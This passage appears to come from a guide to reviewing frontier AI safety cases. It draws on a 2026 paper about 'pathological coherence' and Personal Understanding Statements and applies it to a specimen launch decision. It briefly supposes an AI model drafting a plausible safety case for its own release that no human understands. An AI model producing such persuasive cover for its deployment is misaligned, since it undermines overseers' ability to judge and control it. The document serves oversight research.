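Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, point out that after-the-fact reasons and over-polished safety cases can be very coherent because their writers have left out whatever didn't fit. They call this "pathological coherence" and suggest asking whether the case excludes awkward facts, plays down expert dissent, or is coherent only because someone narrowed its scope.

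The specimen entry looks fairly good on the first two questions but less good on the third. The safety team kept the model under the limit by reading the limit as one attempt per task. That reading may be correct, but it is also convenient, so a reviewer should look for evidence that the team held it before March 17. She should also be suspicious if the file mentions no tests that went wrong and no questions that nobody had time to answer, because real decisions usually involve one or the other.

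### Justifications nobody has understood

An AI model can now write a long, plausible safety case in minutes. A developer could hash it, file it and have the chief executive sign it before launch, and would then have a contemporaneous record of reasons that no human had held. This is especially awkward if the developer wants to release the same model that drafted the case.

Barrett and colleagues argue that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but that this may no longer be true. They want the decision-maker to write a Personal Understanding Statement explaining why she understands the case well enough to decide. For each part, she says whether she can explain and defend it herself or is relying on someone else, and why she trusts that person. She also lists what she doesn't understand and whether the decision depends on it. In the specimen, the chief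 executive wouldn't need to know how to calculate a margin of error, provided she understood that the ten-attempt score could be above the limit.

An AI model could write a written statement too, so Barrett and colleagues suggest tests, such as having the decision-maker defend the case without automated help, or giving her a plausible AI-written argument with a flaw in it to see whether she objects. A reviewer could ask for a recording of such a session.

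The evidence for this approach is thin so far. Four people spent 12 weeks role-playing a fictional robotics company's decision about whether to use an AI coding agent. They found they couldn't justify the original plan and decided instead to invest in more controls and evidence. Writing the statements also made them admit they didn't understand parts of a case they had worked on. But they designed the tests without trying them on anyone, and the team included people who had developed the method.

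It is also unclear how much a chief executive should have to understand personally. She may rely on her chief technology officer, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how she could show that this chain of trust is justified. A reasonable minimum is that she can explain the main objection and what would change her mind. In the specimen, she should be able to say without notes why the 58% worried the tester and what she would do if the full test came back at 64%. If she couldn't, a reviewer should give even good written reasons little weight as an account of why she approved the launch.
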